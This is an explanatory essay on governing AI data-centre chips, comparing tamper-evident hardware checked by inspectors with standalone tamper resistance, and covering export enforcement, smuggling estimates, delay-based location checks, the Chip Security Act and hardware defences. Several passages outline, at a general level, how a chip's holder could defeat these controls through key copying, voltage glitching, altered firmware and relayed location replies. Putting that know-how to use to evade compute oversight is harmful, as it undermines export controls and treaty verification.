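# Tamper evidence with on-site inspection versus standalone tamper resistance for AI chips

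## Two kinds of protection and two settings

Tamper resistance and tamper evidence are two ways to protect a device from the person who holds it. A tamper-resistant device, such as the chip in a bank card, is hard to open or alter. A tamper-evident device may be fairly easy to open, but opening it leaves a trace that somebody can find later. For example, almost anyone can break the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, so the foil works only if the buyer looks at it.

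Tamper resistance and tamper evidence both now matter for AI chips, the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Governments want to know where these chips go and what their owners do with them, and researchers have proposed building some of the checking into the chip. The owner has possession of the chip and could tamper with any such feature. The feature has to withstand attack on its own if no official will see the chip again after its sale, but if inspectors can visit, it may be enough for tampering to leave traces they can find.

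### What the chip would do, and why its owner might interfere

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes features that report where a chip is, features that report how its owner uses it, and features that limit that use. To check location, servers at known places send the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a private key (a secret number that only this chip should hold), and the delay gives an estimate of the distance. Reports on use could cover the amount of computation in a training run or how many chips the owner has wired together. The usual proposal for limiting use is an operating licence, a cryptographic permission that runs out after some time or some amount of work. The chip then stops or slows down until the owner gets a new licence. Intel already sells a similar feature, Intel On Demand, for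 commercial reasons.

The owner can gain from breaking any of these. An owner who copies the private key onto a second chip can leave that chip in an approved country to answer the servers and move the original anywhere. An owner who tampers with the meter can keep computing long after the licence should have run out. O'Gara and colleagues think secret evasion could bring significant economic or military advantages, so companies and states may put serious effort into it.

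Much of chip security exists to keep the owner's secrets safe from outsiders, but here the owner is the attacker, with physical possession of the chip and unlimited time. Today's AI chips are not ready for that. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty hardware governance mechanisms, Ansari (2026), citing an analysis by the research organisation RAND, points out that Nvidia designed the H100 chip's security features for clouds where several customers share a machine. They do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

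### One chip, protected three ways

Suppose the owner of one AI chip wants the private key that signs its location reports.

The designer can make the key hard to reach, for instance by burying the memory that holds it under many layers of wiring and setting the whole board in hard resin. To extract it, the owner then needs a good laboratory, perhaps a focused ion beam (a machine that cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale), and some spare chips to ruin while learning. This is tamper resistance, which O'Gara and colleagues define as protection that is too expensive for some relevant attackers to defeat, but not for all. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker can afford to defeat, which is a very strong claim when the attackers include states.

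The designer can also add tamper response by wrapping the board in a mesh of fine wires connected to a battery and a small circuit that erases the key if a wire is cut. The chip can then no longer prove where it is and, if it needs the key to start, no longer starts. Some versions go further and destroy the chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention a thin layer of explosive-like particles on the silicon that a capacitor can ignite. Tamper response and tamper resistance both work without an inspector present, and together they make up standalone tamper resistance. A drawback of tamper response is that in a cluster of thousands of chips, even a low false alarm rate will regularly disable expensive hardware that nobody touched.

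The designer can instead give the same chip a housing whose surface carries a random pattern, and photograph the pattern at the factory. The owner can still cut through the housing, read the key and use it. But if the design is good, the owner cannot restore the pattern, so an inspector with the photograph will see the cut. This kind of protection is called tamper evidence. O'Gara and colleagues add that the inspector must be able to notice the attack quickly and cheaply. If a trace shows up only when a laboratory saws the chip in half, inspectors will not look for it on many chips.

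*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a tamper-proof chip as, in effect, a tamper-evident chip with enforcement built in. Both must register an intrusion. A tamper-response circuit then acts on it within moments, whereas tamper evidence relies on an inspector who acts weeks or months later, if an inspection happens at all. Until then, the owner can use the chip.

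Engineers have treated these two kinds of protection as alternatives before. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) recounts how the Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for more than twenty years. Afterwards, engineers tried to make stolen keys worthless to buyers. They could build devices that were hard to extract a key from, or devices that would show obvious signs if a key had been taken. The second approach works because a navy that knows it has lost a key can change it, but it assumes that someone loyal to the navy will get to examine the device.

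### A smuggled chip and a declared chip

Now put the chip in two places.

In one setting, an exporter has sold the chip to a buyer in a permitted country, the buyer has passed it to a reseller, and it has ended up in a data centre the exporter has never heard of. Export regulators do not know where the chip is and could not get in if they did. Its new holder can spend a year developing an attack, ruin ten chips in the process, and then use the method on the rest. Tamper evidence is close to worthless here because no inspector would see a cut housing, so whatever protection the chip has must come from resistance and response.

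In the other setting, a state has joined an agreement and entered the chip in a chip register, which lists each chip's identity, owner and location. The state is the host, and it lets an inspector from the other side or from an international body into the data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a visit might go. The inspectors name a random sample of chips by identifier, the operator gives access to them, and the inspectors check each one for tampering. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go much further than visits. It would have states accept continuous on-site verification of how they use their declared chips, and power the chips off wherever the available methods could not give enough assurance.

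The setting depends on whether an inspector can actually get to the chip. Export controls mostly involve smuggled chips and treaties mostly involve declared ones, but there are exceptions. An exporter could make inspections a condition of sale, and a treaty member could leave a second data centre undeclared, which would put its chips as far out of inspectors' reach as smuggled ones.

### Whether the holder minds being caught

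Tamper evidence works only if inspectors can access the chips and the host would rather they not find a broken seal.

In cryptography, a covert adversary is a party that will cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) addressed a different problem from chip security, namely how parties who distrust each other can compute something together without revealing their inputs. It placed the covert adversary between the field's two standard models. In the first, the adversary follows the rules but snoops, which is too optimistic an assumption for most real situations. In the second, the adversary will do anything, and protocols that defended against it were very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert model fit much of business, politics and diplomacy.

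Their definition includes an adjustable deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. Roughly, a protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest side catches an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. A lower ε takes less work to achieve. One of their protocols is already a kind of spot inspection, with circuits in place of chips. One party prepares several scrambled copies of a circuit, and the other opens all but one to check that they were built correctly. With three copies (and a second safeguard set to match), ε is one half, and with ten it is about nine tenths.

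Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring large training runs, applied the idea of a covert adversary to AI chips. Shavit accepted the general understanding that someone with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's security mechanisms. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially with tamper-evident packaging. A verifier could therefore tolerate chips that a state could break, as long as the state could not do so without leaving marks.

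*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, puts the deterrence condition as a simple inequality. Cheating does not pay when

detection probability × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating.

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from the violation, any detection probability above one in ten should deter it. If it would lose only twice as much, the probability must be above one in two. If it would lose nothing, even an inspector who catches every violation won't deter it. Such a state is an overt adversary, a party that will attack the device even if everyone knows it is doing so, and only the hardware can protect against it.

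A covert adversary has a harder task than most attackers. In ordinary computer security, the defender must stop every attack, while the attacker needs only one success. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, points out that this is reversed when a single detection is enough to defeat the attacker. A state that tampers with five thousand chips has to hide the signs of tampering on every chip an inspector might pick.

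Aumann and Lindell's basic guarantee does not stop a cheat from succeeding, and in its weaker forms a cheat who is caught may still learn the other side's secrets. They also define a stronger form in which a caught cheat learns nothing, because the threat of being caught deters less if cheats can keep what they gain. Tamper evidence looks much more like the weaker forms. If inspectors find the cut housings in June and the forbidden training run finished in May, the state still has the model. Shavit suggests sampling on a rolling basis with a lower threshold to catch a run before it is complete, which helps if the inspections are frequent enough.

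Whether a state tampers covertly also depends on its situation, which can change. The same government might hide its tampering carefully while it values an agreement, then stop hiding it once it has decided to leave.

Ansari sorts attackers by capability. Against companies and well-funded private groups, Ansari wants hardware that makes cheating cost more than complying. Against states, which have the laboratories to beat that hardware, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. This weaker barrier is reasonable for a state that has signed an agreement and wants to stay in it. However, the argument depends on the agreement and the inspectors' access, and has little to do with the state's skill. A state laboratory working on smuggled chips is just as capable, but no inspector will check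 those chips for evidence of an attack.

### The 2024 proposal, and what came of it

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave an early and influential account of the trade-off between hardware protection and inspection. In it, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers divide the situations a chip might face into three contexts, which O'Gara and colleagues later adopted. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very heavily and do not mind being discovered.

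Aarne, Fist and Withers then propose reaching strong protection in stages. The quickest step is an update to firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. As an extra precaution, the update could add an early form of operating licence to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. The next step would be tamper-evident chips, which they call relatively feasible and think could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Later generations would work towards full tamper-proofing, to make inspections less necessary.

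The report's stages of hardware development don't match the order of its planned uses well. Its most promising near-term use is export control, but inspectors can seldom reach exported chips, so this use needs hardware from the final stage. International agreements come later in the plan, yet hardware from the middle stage might be enough for them. Hardware suitable for a treaty could therefore be ready before hardware suitable for export enforcement, although no such treaty exists yet.

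In January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security 18 months to 4 years after starting serious technical work. If the firms had started immediately, they would have finished between mid-2025 and the start of 2028. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that tamper-proof chips would take 1 to 5 years to develop, so the goal was not noticeably closer.

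Since then, mostly designs have appeared. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a proposed separate processor beside the AI chip that would attest to what the chip does. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking for a valid licence. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as plausible ideas with no working prototype. Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking where chips are, in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

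Physical inspection, by contrast, is on Ansari's list of measures that governments could deploy now. That is a fair argument for relying on inspectors, but they need tamper evidence to check. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists tamper evidence, as well as tamper response, among the things engineers have yet to make compatible with state-of-the-art AI chips at a reasonable cost.

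People who favour inspection also disagree about how much of it they need. Aarne, Fist and Withers had occasional visits in mind. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is more pessimistic about the hardware. Its author doubts that full assurance against a highly capable attacker will come in the near future, if ever, and therefore assumes cameras, sensors or even vetted guards around the equipment for as long as it is in use. A host might accept a few visits a year but refuse foreign guards in its data centres. For inspection to make up for weaker hardware, at least three conditions must hold: tampering has to leave marks that the host cannot remove, inspectors have to reach enough of the chips soon enough to find those marks, and the host has to care about being caught.

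## What export enforcement can see after a chip is sold

Export control officials seldom see chips after they are sold. They visit some foreign buyers, and Nvidia visits some of its own customers, but these visits are few and need permission. Visitors go to the address on the paperwork, so they won't find chips that were smuggled elsewhere.

### From the licence to the reseller

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. When a sale needs a licence, the exporter tells BIS what it wants to sell, who will receive it and how the buyer plans to use it. BIS judges the application mostly from documents.

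BIS would have difficulty inspecting the chips. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise pointed out that American companies design most of the AI chips they sell abroad but have them made in other countries, which leaves US law enforcement little chance to notice or stop a diversion. The designer often doesn't deal with the final user. A chip may go to a server manufacturer, then a distributor, then a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

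Each of these companies could look at the chip, but their motives differ. The server manufacturer handles the chip directly and could record its identity. The distributor mostly handles boxed servers. Customs officers along the route can open a box, but they enforce their own country's laws and may see nothing wrong with the shipment. The reseller knows best where the server is going next, but it may be the one smuggling it.

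US authorities can sometimes gain access to a shipment in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that they had secretly placed location trackers in shipments they thought likely to end up in China. Such a tracker is useful only until somebody finds it, and officials must first suspect the shipment.

Chip diversion can look like ordinary trade. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips along routes that included university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia over six months through an Indian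 pharmaceutical company.

### End-use checks

BIS inspects exported goods mainly through end-use checks. An official visits a foreign company either before BIS grants a licence, to check whether the company is what it claims to be, or after delivery, to check whether the goods are where they should be. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises both kinds of visit. However, a US statute does not give officials the right to enter a building in another country, so they need the host government's consent and the company's cooperation.

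In the early 2020s BIS had roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and a single officer in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia. BIS carried out a little over a thousand checks in a typical year, with help from embassy staff and from agents who flew in from the United States. These checks covered every sort of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only a fraction involved AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as so limited that a crackdown on chip smuggling has been almost impossible.

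In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the checks and sends its own officials along, under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. Beijing has at times held up visits for long periods. In October 2022 BIS started to penalise Chinese companies for their government's delays. If Beijing prevented a check for sixty days, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After sixty more days, the company could be added to the Entity List, where it would need licences that BIS often refuses. Beijing then let more checks go ahead, and BIS took some companies off the Unverified List. The threat of losing American supplies can therefore secure some access, even in China, but only to companies with declared purchases, because a firm with smuggled servers has no American paperwork for an officer to follow up.

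An end-use check would not reveal much tampering. An officer can confirm that a server is there, ask what it does and compare serial numbers with the export documents, but will have little else to inspect until AI chips come in tamper-evident housings.

### How many chips get away

Tavenner cites an estimate, without naming its source, that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. At the common eight chips per server, it is more than 56,000 servers. There were a couple of thousand end-use checks on all goods over the same two years.

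Nobody has counted these chips. US indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding up their volumes gives a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, have built statistical models to get from the known cases to a total. The hard part is the chips that nobody has detected. If the known schemes add up to N chips and a share h of all smuggling stays hidden, then

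total smuggling = N / (1 − h).

The total is twice N if 50% is hidden and ten times N if 90% is hidden, the two shares Feldgoise uses to illustrate how much depends on the unknown part. The 450,000 figure could therefore be much too high or much too low. But it would have to be too high by an enormous factor for BIS to have a good view of where exported chips end up, and the known cases alone make an error that large hard to believe.

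Feldgoise does not expect enforcement to stop all smuggling. BIS also works from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, and companies' own disclosures, and it aims to find and break up the large smuggling rings. It can do this without inspecting most chips. A rule that depends on every chip's security features staying intact is much more demanding.

### Timing a signal instead of sending an inspector

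Since visits are scarce, many people would like the chip to report its own location. The leading method is the signed reply to a trusted server's challenge, which the server times. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so

distance ≤ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

The true distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. The chip's holder can slow the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Suppose a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore must answer a server there within 5 milliseconds. If the chip were in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, so the chip would fail the test however skilled its owner was.

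This makes the method harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The paper judged a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap. A separate paper with the same title, which drew on interviews with seven professors, also considers a delay-based system practical. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

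Someone who copies a chip's key can fake the chip's location, because the server measures the distance to whatever device signed the reply. An ordinary computer in Singapore with a copy of the key can reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel start from this problem in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

Replacing the firmware can have the same effect without a laboratory. If the firmware can read the key, altered firmware can send it to the computer in Singapore. Even if the key never leaves a protected part of the chip, altered firmware could still pass on a temporary secret. Many designs would have the chip agree on one with the server before the check, because computing a full signature takes time and makes the measurement less precise. The IAPS paper's software-only version is attractive because it could run on existing chips, but that also means it relies on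 whatever protection their firmware already has. A reliable check would need tamper-resistant firmware, and location checks were meant to avoid the need for tamper resistance.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical quirks of its hardware instead of by a key, which would leave no key to steal. In tests on a handful of chips, their prototype recognised those it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy. Enforcement would require the method to work across hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them nearly identical, ageing and running hot, and to withstand owners who deliberately make one chip imitate another.

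Signal timing can still help. Each chip should have its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys unless one flaw exposed them all. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. A smuggler also has the easier option of letting the chip stop responding. Unless the chip needs a successful check to keep running, it continues computing, and BIS learns only that one chip has stopped responding and who bought it.

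Even a chip's correct location may not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale. I think the first objection is stronger, since a company in China can rent a chip in Singapore over the internet.

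CSET compared five ways of checking where chips are: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation by signal timing. Only physical inspection and signal timing were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection in every one. This is a good reason for export enforcement to start with signal timing and send people to follow up suspicious cases, as Feldgoise suggests. The comparison is less relevant to a treaty, because inspectors would also want to know what someone had done to a chip that was in the right place.

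### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required exporters to put "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export and to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 defines those mechanisms broadly enough to include inspections by people. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a self-described non-expert, quotes the text at length. A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The options include signal-based location checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the end user's approved destination. The Commerce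 Department would choose among about four options, and any one of them could be enough, so the bill allows inspections but does not guarantee them. Rehman also objects that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, so a company could move things out before the auditors arrive.

The committee's version gives everyone more time than the original did:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
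|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms themselves | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these dates, basic mechanisms would arrive by the end of 2027 and stronger ones perhaps not until the end of 2030. The basic mechanisms only have to use techniques that are feasible at enactment, so they would have to rely on roughly the tamper resistance that chips have now. The reporting rule is still useful because it would at least create a record when a chip stops confirming its location. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable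 time for repairs, to confirm that a chip is outside the forbidden countries, and they would have to include evidence of attempted tampering.

Chip companies have publicly opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more relaxed in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a November report by Newsroom America. Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Nvidia already sells a tool that does part of what the bill requires, so it is hard to argue that the requirements are completely infeasible. But the checks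 do seem untested against a determined attacker.

Other critics worry about surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location data would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may well reassure buyers, but it also means that BIS would often see only what a company chose to pass on. Beijing objects to the whole package, and by July 2026 was calling the American measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

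By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time. A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other export-control bills. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and the text was due within days. On the morning of Scott's announcement, the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at no more than 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing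 legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The odds have presumably improved since, but the final wording could still change the list of mechanisms or the deadlines.

### Inspection as a condition of sale

A seller can ask for access in return for chips, and Nvidia has started to do so. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. In Southeast Asia, it has reportedly made monitoring a condition of official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking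 of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

Export rules could go further. A licence could require the buyer to keep a list of its chips, admit auditors at short notice, let them examine housings and seals, and ask permission before moving or reselling any of the chips. A buyer that refused would get no more chips. This is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new hardware every year or two, and losing its supply would probably cost it more than it could earn by selling a few hundred chips on the side. Such a company is a covert adversary at worst, so tamper evidence could work much as it would under a treaty. Rehman points to a clause in the bill that would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. That record could become the start of a chip register.

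However, the buyer's signature does not bind the buyer's government, which can still refuse visas to American officials or bar them from a data centre it considers sensitive. Private auditors or Nvidia's own staff might get in more easily, although Nvidia has an interest in keeping its customers. The threat to cut off supply also weakens as a country makes more of its own chips. Washington still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, so it could in principle attach inspection terms to them. But Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that access to the H200 does not seem to have slowed China's push for a home-grown AI industry, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips.

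Such conditions of sale mostly can't be enforced on diverted chips. If an auditor expects 4,000 chips at an approved site and finds 3,600, BIS learns that 400 are missing and whom to ask about them. It may be able to punish the buyer and stop the next shipment, unless the buyer is a shell company that has already closed. But the auditor still doesn't know where the 400 chips are. Their new holder didn't agree to the conditions, expects no further deliveries from Nvidia, and has no reason to let anyone in. New conditions also come too late for the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China.

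## How a chip can protect itself without inspection

A chip that nobody will ever inspect has to rely on its own parts for protection. Engineers have built self-protecting devices for decades, mostly to guard banks' cryptographic keys, and they protect them in layers. Inside the chip, a signature check controls which firmware runs. Around the chip, a mesh and sensors detect break-in attempts, and a circuit responds when any of them is triggered.

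### Firmware and keys

With secure boot, the manufacturer signs every version of the chip's firmware, and the chip checks the signature each time it starts. A holder who deletes the licence check from the firmware also invalidates the signature, so the chip won't load the altered version. Older firmware is still validly signed but may have known flaws, so rollback protection keeps a version number in the chip's secure memory and rejects earlier versions.

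Secure boot detects only bad signatures, and someone with physical access to the chip can interfere with the check itself. According to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of their series on chips with built-in guarantees, the most common physical attack is a brief disturbance of the supply voltage, which can make a chip accept unsigned firmware. Designers can have the chip repeat the check and compare the results, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

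The chip also needs somewhere to keep the private key that signs its reports. Many chips hold such secrets in fuses, tiny links that the factory sets in a pattern that lasts without power. The pattern is physical, so someone with the right microscope can photograph it. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, prefers a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that measures small accidental differences between the chip's transistors and turns them into a key. The key is not stored while the power is off, so it can't be photographed then. No factory can make two chips with the same differences. Heat and voltage make the measurement noisy, so the chip has to correct the errors to get the same key every time.

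A "strong" PUF can answer a huge number of challenges, and a "weak" one only a few. Weak PUFs are already common in commercial devices, and they are safer for now because attackers have used machine learning to predict the answers of strong ones. But a PUF in the chip's memory protects only its own key, so it doesn't stop someone from cutting into the rest of the chip.

Software attacks can also expose a key that could not be read with a microscope. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on EPYC Milan, an AMD server processor, that extracts the root secret behind the processor's signed reports. The attack exploits flaws in the firmware and in the circuit that controls access to the fuses, and it requires no physical work on the chip.

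### The mesh and the sensors

The next layer is the wire mesh in the walls of the chip's housing. The wire runs back and forth so closely that a drill or needle should not fit between the lines. A circuit constantly measures either the wire's resistance, which jumps if somebody cuts the wire, or its capacitance (how much charge it holds), which changes if something disturbs the wire. The mesh protects everything behind it, including the key, the memory and the connections between components.

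A sensor that detects intrusions by measuring the resistance of copper wires can miss an intrusion that changes the reading too little. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so warming by 50 degrees raises the reading by about 20% without any tampering. Designers can compare neighbouring wires with each other instead of with a fixed value, but they still have to allow some drift, and allowing more makes it easier for an attacker to go undetected.

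Radio waves can monitor both the walls of the housing and the space inside. An antenna sends out waves, a receiver records how they bounce, and a new hole or tool changes the recorded pattern. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of the prototype they cite have so far used only metal probes, so its response to glass or ceramic ones is unknown.

Other sensors each detect a particular kind of attack. A light sensor in a dark housing trips when someone opens it. Voltage detectors react to disturbances that can defeat secure boot. Temperature sensors guard against extreme cold, which can make memory keep its contents longer after the power goes off, and also track how fast the temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne add detectors for lasers and radiation. None of these helps against an attack the designer didn't think of. An attacker might also target the one circuit that collects all the readings,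 so Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger the response by itself.

Chipmakers are starting to build some of this into the silicon. The front of a modern chip is covered by many layers of wiring, so attackers can often get in more easily through the bare silicon at the back. On 12 November 2026, AMD announced a line of chips with a second, sensor-carrying piece of silicon bonded across the whole back, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. If someone damages or removes the sensor layer, the chip does not start. The chips also have two kinds of voltage detector, to catch disturbances on two supply lines at once. AMD expects production in the first half of 2028. The chips are meant for uses such as defence systems and network equipment, and the largest does fewer than a fifth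 as many 8-bit operations per second as an Nvidia H100. Still, the announcement is evidence that this kind of protection can be a standard product.

Active sensors need power even while the chip is being shipped, so the housing needs a battery. When the battery runs down, the chip has to either disable itself or go unguarded. Disabling the chip would hurt an honest buyer who left some servers in a warehouse, but leaving it unguarded would let a smuggler tamper with it once the battery died. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that sellers could keep the chips powered during shipment, much as food companies keep goods refrigerated.

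### Enclosures that lose their key

A PUF enclosure can do without the battery. It derives the key from the electrical properties of the mesh in its own walls, which vary by accident from one enclosure to the next. Someone who drills through the wall changes those properties, so the next time the chip starts it computes a wrong key, and it can't read anything encrypted with the right one. Nothing has to detect the drill, because the damage itself destroys the key. (An inspector could also use such an enclosure as a kind of seal.)

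This works best while the chip is off. Deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop someone who breaks in while the chip is running, whereas an active sensor can respond within milliseconds. The same circuit can first measure the mesh to get the key and then monitor the mesh for changes. A running chip also has to move the key along its internal wires, where a skilled attacker might read it, so the enclosure should make those wires impossible to reach without first ruining the mesh.

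Deciding what to encrypt is harder. Losing the key disables an AI chip only if the key protects something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. But if every chip of a model uses the same firmware, an attacker who gets one readable copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, can load it onto any number of chips with broken enclosures. Security engineers call this a class break, meaning a method that works on every device of a type. The enclosure could instead protect calibration values that differ from chip to chip. The attacker would then need the factory's tuning procedure, but an employee could leak that too.

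### What the chip does when a sensor trips

The mildest response to tampering is to erase the chip's keys. This is quick and cheap, and commercial devices already do it, but it stops a smuggler only if the chip needs a key to start and the smuggler cannot supply a new one.

Petrie and Aarne therefore consider responses that permanently disable the chip. Capacitors can charge during normal operation and, when a sensor trips, discharge into the chip at a voltage that destroys its circuits. This requires only simple additions to the board, so a manufacturer could use it in existing designs. But if the chip is unplugged for long enough, the capacitors may lose their charge unless a battery maintains it.

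Antifuses could disable a chip more thoroughly. An antifuse is a gap in a circuit that a high voltage permanently turns into a connection. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them across a chip that works only while they have the right pattern. Once a tampering signal has set them all, repairing the chip would mean undoing microscopic changes all over it. But the designer has to include antifuses from the start, so they can't protect chips that already exist. Other proposals use acid, or a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip.

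The chip's tamper response has to finish before an attacker can stop it. An attacker who first cuts the line between the sensor and the capacitor, or drains the battery, disables the response and keeps a working chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends connecting the defences so that each checks and can trigger the others. The attacker then can't take the system apart and study one piece at a time.

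### FIPS 140 level 4

The usual benchmark for this kind of protection is FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. It has four levels. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as seals or a coating that shows damage. At level 3, the device must also erase its keys if someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires a complete envelope that is very likely to detect penetration from any direction and that erases the keys immediately. A level 4 device must also protect its keys at temperatures and voltages outside the normal range. The standard recommends level 4 for places with no other physical protection, and a chip in a smuggler's data centre would be in roughly that situation.

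Very few products reach level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a smaller company called Private Machines. IBM's 4770 is a plug-in card inside a boundary that responds to tampering. Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 is a separate box that immediately erases its secrets after a physical tamper event, according to *Certificate #3932* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company has also enclosed a whole server, the ENFORCER SRX1. *Private Machines*, a page from its business partner HashiCorp, describes the server as the first of its kind at level 4.

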